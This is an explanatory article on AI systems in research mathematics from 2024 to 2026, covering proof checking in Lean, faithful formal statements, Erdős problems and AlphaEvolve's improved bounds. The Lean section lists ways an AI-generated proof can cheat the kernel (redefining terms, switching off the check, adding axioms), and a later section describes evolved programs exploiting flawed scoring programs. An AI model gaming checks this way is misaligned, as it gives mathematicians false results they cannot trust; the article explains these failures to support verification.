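# AI assistance in research mathematics, 2024 to 2026

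## How a mathematical result is found and checked

Research mathematicians try to prove or refute unsettled statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects. They call such a statement a conjecture when they expect it to be true. A conjecture becomes a theorem once somebody derives it from axioms and earlier theorems, and is refuted if somebody finds a counterexample. Computers have helped with this work for half a century. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by having a computer check a very long list of cases, though Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that people devised the strategy for reducing the problem to those cases. Since 2024, language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next, have supplied more and more of the strategy as well.

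In early 2024, language models could help mathematicians with prose and code, but very little with mathematics. The systems that produced mathematical results were specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a program for geometric deduction and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Other neural networks suggested the next step in a computer-checked proof or searched for small counterexamples in graph theory, always using moves that people had fixed beforehand. Scientific American's interview with the Fields medallist Terence Tao, *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*, presented that role as still in the future. In September 2024, Tao tested a newer OpenAI model and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", as Nicholson (2026)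 recounts in *Terence Tao*.

As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Liu's chronology begins in January 2026 with minor problems that most mathematicians regarded as low-hanging fruit. It goes on to a disproof in May that many thought worthy of a top journal, and then to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he reported that the best models were ahead of him on some tasks. The systems' ability still varies a good deal from one area of mathematics to another. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao expects a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can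 verify them, write them up readably or absorb them.

### Four separate jobs

Establishing a mathematical result involves four tasks: finding it, checking that it is correct, confirming that it is new, and understanding it well enough to explain it and build on it. A mathematician who spent two years on a proof usually did a good part of all four along the way, so there was little reason to separate them. A model can find a result in an afternoon without completing the other three tasks.

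Tao arrives at a similar division by starting with the crudest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and revising it each time it falls short. Pursuing that goal alone produces many wrong proofs, so the proofs must also be verified. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the model, so it also needs exposition. Other mathematicians must then digest the result, and finally somebody must give it its natural form in the textbooks. Tao calls this final stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable. Exposition, digestion and canonicalization are degrees of understanding, and Tao doubts that software can speed up the later ones much.

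A correct proof can repeat one already in print, so novelty has to be checked separately. The Combinatorics Foundation's rules for paying out old prize money, on its page *Erdős Problems*, require that the mathematical community has accepted the solution, that a peer-reviewed journal has published it, and that no earlier solution exists. Even a first solution may contain no new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that a famously hard problem can be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a significant idea from repackaged old ones. A result can also be correct without being worthwhile. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, gives the example in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* of a computer certifying that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

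### The generator–verifier gap

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Trial division factors 8,633 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first twenty-three primes fail, and the twenty-fourth, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking this answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. This difference in effort is the generator–verifier gap, and it grows quickly with the size of the number. For a product of two 50-digit primes, trial division takes something like 10<sup>47</sup> steps, while multiplying the factors by the school method takes 2,500 one-digit products. Other factoring methods are far faster than trial division, but finding the factors still takes much more work than checking them.

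The number 8,641 is prime, so it has no pair of smaller factors that a sceptic could multiply to check the claim. The sceptic has to divide it by all twenty-four primes below its square root and see that each division leaves a remainder, or else follow an argument that makes the divisions unnecessary. Most of mathematics looks more like this than like checking a factorisation. Adamczewski and Bloom think the vast majority of open problems lack the generator–verifier gap that factoring has, because they call for a proof of a general statement, which cannot be confirmed by exhibiting one graph or one polynomial.

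### Running a scoring program

When the answer to a problem is an explicit object, a short program can test it. For example, the program might count the points in a proposed set and confirm that no two are too close together. Each test takes little computer time and no human attention, so a search can run millions of them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, depends on this kind of testing. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its list of open problems includes only those with solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read AI-generated proofs each time.

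Writing the scoring program takes the most effort and is where mistakes occur. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems from its list of problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. A program can also accept answers it should reject. HorizonMath, a benchmark that asks for exact formulas, accepts a formula if its value agrees with a known number to high precision, so its makers added a language model as judge to reject answers that merely spell out the digits. The formulas that pass are still, in their words, "best regarded as conjectures until proven". Epoch AI also estimates that between 10 and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form, and a scoring program can't identify which ones, however many candidates fail.

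### Having experts read the proof

A natural-language proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, so someone has to read it to check it. This took a lot of work in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems that they had solved but never published. In its second round, four systems attempted ten problems. Thirty expert referees read the 39 submissions, with two or three referees to each, or at least 78 readings in total. According to Tao, the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The organisers would need to repeat all of this refereeing for every new system.

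The First Proof referees were paid for judgement that no program supplies. They weighed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations along with correctness, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But referees make mistakes and disagree, and no mathematician can personally verify everything a new paper rests on, so most rely on journals and colleagues they trust. This worked tolerably while proofs were scarce. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom described papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had generated the proof, checked it and written it up: "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

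Language models can do some of the refereeing at a fraction of the cost, but their reviews don't settle whether a proof is correct. Liu describes a number-theory proof that three leading AI systems reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, which uses one agent to propose errors and another to test whether they are real, then found one. When a model finds no errors, that is some evidence that the proof is correct, but it is hard to say how much.

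### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

The remaining option is to write the proof so that a computer can check every step. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for this purpose, and formalization is the work of translating ordinary mathematics into it. Lean users share a library, Mathlib, so that nobody has to start from the axioms each time. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, many of them generated automatically. One of the theorems is Euclid's, that there are infinitely many primes. Mathlib has it in this form:

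```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

In words, the theorem is that for every natural number n there is a prime p that is at least n. The proof takes p to be the smallest factor, other than 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 5, n! + 1 is 120 + 1 = 121, whose smallest factor other than 1 is 11. The proof uses a theorem already in Mathlib to show that such a p is always prime. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!, and since it also divides n! + 1, it would have to divide 1, which no prime does. So p is at least n.

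A person or an AI system can write a proof in Lean. Lean expands it into a fully explicit chain of steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the chain, so readers don't need to trust the software that helped write the proof. Checking is also fast. On the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of proof checkers, the fastest checker gets through all of Mathlib in 63 seconds.

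Most of the labour in formalization goes into writing the proof. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 researchers to New York for a two-week Lean workshop, where one group spent five eight-hour days on the last pieces of formalizing a theorem, more than a century old, about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. AI now does much of this work, but gaps in Mathlib are still an obstacle. An argument may depend on standard results that nobody has formalized, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that formalizing those results can take more work than formalizing the argument itself.

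An AI system may also cheat by finding a way around the kernel to get a proof accepted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. A submission might redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, switch off the kernel check through a debugging option, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The manual recommends checking such proofs with a tool called Comparator, which compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, allows only approved axioms (Lean has three standard ones), and reruns the proof through the kernel in isolation. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the checking software, its sandbox, and the statement itself.

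### The faithful-statement problem

The kernel checks that a formal statement has a proof, but it cannot check whether the statement means what mathematicians intend. For example, someone copying a formal version of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes might replace the symbol for "and" with the arrow for "if … then". The statement would become "for every n there is a p such that, if n is at most p, then p is prime." Choosing p = 2 proves this for every n, because 2 is prime and the "if … then" therefore holds. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though the statement no longer means that there are infinitely many primes.

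Even careful people often write formal statements that differ in meaning from the original mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, whose contributors have found and fixed 291 unfaithful ones. Nearly half of these misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. Another 35% came from quirks of Lean, in which the natural numbers start at 0 and 3 − 5 equals 0. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, which is impossible in Lean because it gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above the polynomial's degree are 0. In a pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of an AI system's formalizations of graduate-level analysis also differed in meaning from the original.

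Only a person who knows the subject can confirm that a formal statement matches the intended problem, and experienced users of Lean ask about this first. When news spread in November 2025 that an AI prover had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that somebody who cared about such problems first needed to confirm the statement. The statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it.

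Even when a formal statement is faithful and its proof has been accepted, a prose version published beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a bad proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted, but the written argument was still wrong. This hardly matters for a one-line claim, but in a long paper, other mathematicians may later use a lemma from the prose that no computer has checked.

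### Erdős's problems and the word "open"

Many of the early tests of AI in research mathematics used problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands, mostly about whole numbers and finite structures such as networks, and offered cash prizes for some of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. The problems vary enormously in difficulty. Several shaped whole fields, while others lay forgotten in letters and minor papers.

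Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems had been solved, and in early 2023 began a list for personal use. Bloom put it online as erdosproblems.com, using code written by ChatGPT and thinking perhaps nobody would visit. The site started with a couple of hundred problems. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where amateurs and professionals began to work together. AI companies came to see the site as a ready-made benchmark. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in a snapshot of 17 October 2026, of which 576 had been resolved and 318 had a solution in Lean.

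On Erdős Problems, "open" means that Bloom does not know of a solution. The site's disclaimer says that a problem's status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and advises readers to search the literature before spending much effort. The caution is reasonable because solutions can be hard to trace. For problem 882, about sets of numbers whose sums never divide one another, a paper by Erdős published in 1998, two years after he died, credits a proof to a colleague named Sándor but gives no reference. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, including some that had been solved years before.

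## AlphaEvolve and better bounds from evolved programs

Better bounds were among the first new mathematical results from language models. A bound is a proved limit on an unknown quantity, and a better bound narrows the range in which the quantity can lie. Some bounds require a general argument, but others follow from a single explicit object, called a construction. For example, finding a set of 500 points with some required property proves that the largest such set has at least 500 points. If a program can test and score such constructions, a machine can do most of the searching.

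### FunSearch and cap sets

Google DeepMind applied this idea in FunSearch, published in December 2023. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. Here, a cap set is a collection of eight-digit strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to 00000000 when each position is added separately and only the remainder after division by 3 is kept. Using only the digits 0 and 1 gives a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 strings, because three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 only when they are all the same. FunSearch wrote a program that outputs a cap set of 512 strings, which beat the previous record, according to the survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025).

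A conventional search makes small changes to an object and keeps those that raise its score. FunSearch instead changed programs that generate the object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the advantage using networks of 50 points that contain no triangle and no loop of four links. The best such network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is very regular, so a short program can describe it. The many mediocre networks where a conventional search gets stuck usually have no short description, so a search through programs tends to avoid them. However, a search through programs can make far fewer attempts, because generating a new program with a language model takes vastly more computation than moving one link.

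### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2025, uses this method with fewer limits. FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and its tests can run for hours on many processors. It also uses stronger models and needs only thousands of attempts, while FunSearch needed millions from a small model.

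Georgiev and colleagues and the engineering study *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe a run in much the same way:

1. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs so far and puts them into a prompt, together with the user's advice.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
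4. The scoring program runs the new version within a fixed time limit and gives it a number.
5. Programs that work and score well join the stock for later rounds. To stop the stock filling up with near-copies, AlphaEvolve also takes account of differences such as length, or lets several groups of programs evolve separately.
6. The cycle starts again from step 2.

The language model itself stays the same throughout, and only the stock of programs improves.

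In the simplest use of this loop, each program writes out one construction, so each call to the language model, which is the slow step, yields only one candidate. Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for constructions instead. They gave each program a time budget, 100 seconds for example, to improve on the best construction so far, and scored it by the best object it found. One call to the model could then produce a program that tried millions of candidates. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run and those that make fine adjustments later, so the final object may come from a chain of different programs. It can be hard to understand why such a search worked, but mathematicians can study the object it found.

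They also tried a harder version, in which one program must produce a good construction for every size. They used it to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of grid points that contain a line in every direction. On a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved the formula, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used more advanced mathematics, which AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

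### The minimum overlap problem

Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. The aim is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of n numbers, A and B, so that when every member of B is subtracted from every member of A, the most frequent difference occurs as few times as possible. For n = 2, the split A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} gives the differences −2, −3, −1 and −2, so −2 occurs twice. The split A = {1, 4}, B = {2, 3} gives −1, −2, 2 and 1, with no repeats. As n grows, the lowest achievable count approaches a fixed fraction of n, but nobody knows exactly what that fraction is.

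For large n, what matters is how densely A fills each stretch of the numbers. Haugland (2016), in *The minimum overlap problem revisited*, cites a theorem of Swinnerton-Dyer that reduces the problem to step functions, which are functions whose graphs consist of flat pieces. Let f be a step function on the interval from −1 to 1 that gives the density of A. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and the area under it is 1. The density of B is then g = 1 − f. Sliding one function along the other by a distance x gives the overlap

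∫ f(t) g(t + x) dt,

where both functions count as 0 outside the interval. The score of f is its largest overlap over all x. The unknown fraction is the lowest level that scores can approach, so the score of any single f is an upper bound on it.

Take three steps, each 2/3 wide, with heights 1/3, 5/6 and 1/3. The area is 2/3 × 3/2 = 1, as required, and g has heights 2/3, 1/6 and 2/3. With no shift, the overlap is

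2/3 × (1/3 × 2/3 + 5/6 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 2/3) = 7/18, or about 0.389.

A shift of one step gives

2/3 × (1/3 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/3) = 11/27, or about 0.407.

A shift of two steps gives only 4/27, and shifts in the other direction give the same values. Between whole steps the overlap changes linearly, so it cannot exceed the larger of the values at the two ends. The largest overlap is therefore 11/27, which proves that the unknown fraction is at most 0.408.

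Raising the outer heights to about 0.342 and lowering the middle one to about 0.816 improves the bound. This increases the overlap with no shift and decreases the overlap at a shift of one step, so that both equal 0.4. The table on Haugland's website, *The minimum overlap problem*, also gives 0.4 as the best value for three steps. More steps allow lower scores, but more overlaps must then be kept down at once. Haugland's 2016 record used 51 steps and gave 0.380927.

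AlphaEvolve lowered the bound to 0.380924 with a function of 95 steps. Checking a function of that length takes only 189 sums like the ones above.

By September 2026, four more records had followed. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used TTT-Discover, which continues to train the language model on the one problem it is trying to solve. Their function has 600 steps and is asymmetric, although mathematicians had expected the best function to be symmetric. Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) gives a slightly better function, also with 600 steps. *A curated collection of optimization constants*, a public list that Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao maintain, includes another record from April. In *EvoDuet*, Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) added web search to the evolutionary loop. Their program downloaded step functions that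 others had published and improved the best one with a standard optimizer.

| Date | Source of the record | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Haugland | 0.380927 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| January 2026 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.380876 |
| March 2026 | Together AI | 0.380871 |
| April 2026 | A team listed in *A curated collection of optimization constants* | 0.380868 |
| September 2026 | Jeong and colleagues | 0.380859 |

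The five records since May 2025 lowered the bound by 0.000068 in total. Haugland's 2016 function had lowered it by 0.001075, about sixteen times as much. The bound had less room to fall by 2025, because mathematicians had also proved that the fraction is at least 0.379.

Proving that lower bound is a different task, because it has to hold for every possible function. White (2022), in *Erdős' minimum overlap problem*, proved 0.379005 by solving an easier problem that allows every legitimate function and some illegitimate ones, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum. White thought the method's limit was not much above 0.379. In June 2026 Kim and Pilanci, in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, raised the bound to 0.37912 with two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. One agent proposed extra conditions to exclude some of the illegitimate functions. The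 other checked that each condition was valid and looked for a legitimate function that broke it. The conditions that helped came from the requirement that f stay between 0 and 1 at every point, a requirement White's version had not used explicitly.

A computer calculation that tracks rounding errors confirms the final number, but people had to check the argument that the new conditions are valid. The gain of 0.000115 is larger than the combined gain of all five upper-bound records.

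### Matrix multiplication and kissing numbers

The AlphaEvolve result that drew the most attention in May 2025 was a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. A program can check the new scheme by expanding the 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones.

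Readers soon pointed to older schemes that needed no more multiplications than this. Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 rests on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each of the 16 entries in a 4×4 product is the sum of two expressions like the one on the left. The first term on the right therefore requires 32 multiplications in all. The products a₁a₂ depend only on the row and the products b₁b₂ only on the column, so each set adds 8, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

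Unlike Winograd's, AlphaEvolve's scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Winograd's identity relies on b₂a₂ equaling a₂b₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices. With a scheme that doesn't rely on this, a large matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block split again in the same way, saving work at every level. Strassen's had been the best general scheme of this kind for 4×4 matrices, although Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications in 2022 for arithmetic with only 0 and 1. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a 48-multiplication scheme that doesn't use complex numbers.

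AlphaEvolve's scheme offers a modest practical gain for very large matrices. Applied repeatedly, it multiplies two n×n matrices in roughly n<sup>2.79</sup> steps, compared with n<sup>2.81</sup> for Strassen's. The theoretical record listed in *A curated collection of optimization constants* is about n<sup>2.37</sup>.

AlphaEvolve also improved a bound on a kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For circles in a plane, the number is 6. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, while the best upper bound is 868. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and had the scoring program add up how far each pair overlapped, so a total of zero would mean a valid arrangement. Because computers round numbers, the search stopped at a total below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, which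 is small enough for a short mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists.

### The study of 67 problems

In November 2025 Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner published results, including failures, for 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best-known answer in most cases and improved it in several. Google DeepMind had earlier reported matches on about 75% of a set of more than 50 problems and improvements on about 20%. The matches are not all comparable, because several of the 67 were solved textbook problems, such as inequalities whose best case is a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve immediately or within a few rounds, probably because the language model recognised the problem.

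Some of the improvements depended on advice from the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the old bound of 2.6571 until the mathematicians supplied code for a classical family of such sets, after which it reached 2.6390. In another experiment, they told AlphaEvolve how small a solution could be, but not how to build one. It had not come close before this hint, and afterwards it found several constructions of the right size. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

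The misses include the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, for which mathematicians have proved that the exact constant is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 by itself and about 1.533 with hints. On a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, its best upper bound was 0.3216, but other researchers had already announced 0.3102. The May 2025 announcement had presented 0.3521 as an improvement on this problem. That bound beat the 0.353 from one earlier paper's construction, but a second paper had lowered the bound to 0.32831 before the announcement.

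### How much time it saves

Setting up a problem took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours on average. For a problem about overlapping triangles, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction within five to ten rounds, or one to two hours. Beating the published bound on one inequality with a cheap language model cost a few dollars in fees. They expect a conventional numerical search would usually take much longer to set up, which seems plausible, but they did not time one.

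The few hours also leave out the time needed to learn the system. Georgiev and colleagues say that they became better at prompting with practice, and their first problem went badly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent "significant effort over many months" discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. A small change to the score can greatly affect the results. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, counting the touching pairs gives the search little guidance, because a near miss scores the same as a distant one. A score that uses the distances between the cylinders led to better results, faster.

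Several of the records did not last long, and the quickest to fall was on sums and differences of sets. Let U be a set of whole numbers that starts at 0. The more its differences outnumber its sums, the better the bound it gives. The set {0, 1, 3} has six different sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven different differences (from −3 to 3). A formula turns these counts and the largest member of U into a lower bound on a constant θ:

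1 + log(7/6) / log(2 × 3 + 1) ≈ 1.079.

AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 numbers to raise the best lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Before the end of May 2025, Gerbicz's *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* raised it to 1.173050, a larger gain than AlphaEvolve's. Gerbicz's set has more than 10<sup>43,546</sup> members, too many for any computer to list, but its regular structure makes the counts possible to calculate. Zheng's *Sums and differences of sets* (2025) extended the construction to sets of unlimited size and raised the bound to 1.173077. In May 2026 the record rose to 1.1740744. People found the better idea, though AlphaEvolve may have prompted their work by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

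In a quick experiment, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound for another inequality from 0.88922 to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with a standard optimization method. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It found a similar method after a few hours and eventually reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces.

### Programs that exploit the score

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring program. For example, a scoring program might estimate the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve that drops almost to zero at those points and is high everywhere else will appear to have almost no area. If the score divides by this estimate, the curve gets an enormous score even though it doesn't prove a better bound.

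Georgiev and colleagues ran into this with the first problem they tried, which concerns how large the overlap between a function and its shifted copies can stay over a range of shifts. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. It always settled on a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and got an impossibly high score. The mistake was easy to notice in this case, but a false score only slightly above the record would have been much harder to spot.

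They found other loopholes of this kind. Some scoring programs checked only selected points when testing whether a function was positive, and some used a cheap language model that gave unreliable answers. Exploiting such loopholes is common in machine learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising solutions, many of which exploit a badly specified goal.

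The usual remedy is to restrict the candidates or make the arithmetic exact. With step functions of fixed width, as in the minimum overlap problem, a program can calculate the overlaps exactly. For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues wrote both a fast scoring program that used rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. In October 2026, *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) proved a better bound for the shifted-copies problem. It defines its function with whole numbers and supplies a short certificate, so a reader can confirm the bound without numerical integration.

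### Simpler searches

Because AlphaEvolve's code is not public, other groups have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. These systems differ in how they select programs, maintain variety and divide work between models, but how much these features contribute is open to question.

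*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same family.

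The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The batch method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of them, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget. Because of the cost, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences between the methods mean little.

The simple methods fell well short on some problems. In 11 dimensions they found arrangements of 438 spheres, against AlphaEvolve's 593, though ShinkaEvolve found only 402. On minimum overlap all three methods ended between 0.3810 and 0.3812, worse than Haugland's 2016 record. A larger budget can make up some of the difference. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew 25,600 independent samples from an open model, and the best of them beat AlphaEvolve on minimum overlap. The model was newer, so the comparison does not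 isolate the effect of the search method. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) presents another simple search, also tested on minimum overlap, as better than evolution.

The problem's formulation mattered more than the choice of search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem about a function and its Fourier transform to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 on the same budget. AlphaEvolve's loop had gained only 0.0002 on the original version. Prompts also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached the best-known result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Comparisons in which each system has its own prompt may therefore measure the hints as much as the system.

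### Networks for complexity theory and Ramsey numbers

A single construction can prove something about objects of every size when an existing theorem connects the two. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures: Hardness of Approximation* (2025) used AlphaEvolve in this way. One of its problems, MAX-CUT, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division of a large network is hard, so computer scientists also ask how tight an upper limit a fast algorithm can prove on the fraction of links that run between the groups in any division.

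The study considered large random networks in which each point has four links. When the points of such a network are divided into two groups, a fast algorithm can guarantee that the share of links running between the groups never exceeds some figure. Earlier work showed that, if a certain conjecture is true, a single finite network with evenly spread links and a division that cuts many of them limits how low that figure can be for typical large networks. AlphaEvolve found a network that puts the limit at 113/124, or about 91% of the links. The study obtained similar limits for the size of the largest set of points with no links among them.

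In March 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta applied AlphaEvolve to one of the best-known problems about networks in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures: Ramsey Numbers*. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n such that every network of n points contains either r points that are all linked to each other or s points with no links between them. If five points are linked in a ring, no three are all linked to each other and no three are all unlinked, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. Its exact value is 6. For larger r and s, mathematicians mostly have only bounds.

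AlphaEvolve improved nine lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. Five rose by 1, and the largest gain was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219. Earlier researchers had usually written a special search program for each handful of cases, and some never described how their programs worked. AlphaEvolve produced the search programs for all nine improvements, matched many other records, and recovered the exact value wherever it is known. The range of cases it handled is better evidence of saved labour than the size of the gains.

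Checking a Ramsey construction takes more work than checking a step function. To confirm that R(4, 20) is at least 237, a program must check that every set of 20 points in a network of 236 has at least one link within it. There are more than 10<sup>28</sup> such sets, so the program needs an algorithm that rules out many of them at once.

AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bound for R(4, 20) from 234 to 237. Five months later, *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) raised it by another 15. In October 2026, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) added bounds of 135 for R(6, 8) and 345 for R(8, 10), neither of which was among AlphaEvolve's nine bounds.

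## GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, two mathematicians used GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest language model, to look for published answers to problems listed as open on the website Erdős Problems. They found ten, and an OpenAI vice president announced them as solutions to unsolved problems. Mathematicians can check a new bound against the best published one, but many of Erdős's questions ask for a yes or a no, so checking whether an answer is new means searching for earlier answers.

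### The posts of October 2025

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the website one evening and thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney used to search Google in such cases until a reference turned up. This time, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney gave the problem to ChatGPT, which named a paper that solved it.

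On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, described the result on X, calling GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search". He put "solved" in quotation marks and explained that the model had found a solution from 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes this post and those that followed. Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they searched for solutions to the other open problems. Sellke reported finding solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more.

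Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions" for ten "previously unsolved" problems on the list and had got part of the way on eleven more. He described all of them as "open for decades". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that GPT-5 had "found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked OpenAI for believing its own publicity.

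Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports that Weil deleted the post and said it was based on a misunderstanding of Sellke's. Bubeck also deleted a later post, which about 100,000 people had seen, and said readers had misunderstood it. The AI critic Gary Marcus did not believe him. The technology site The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had done but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", which can mean working them out or locating them in print.

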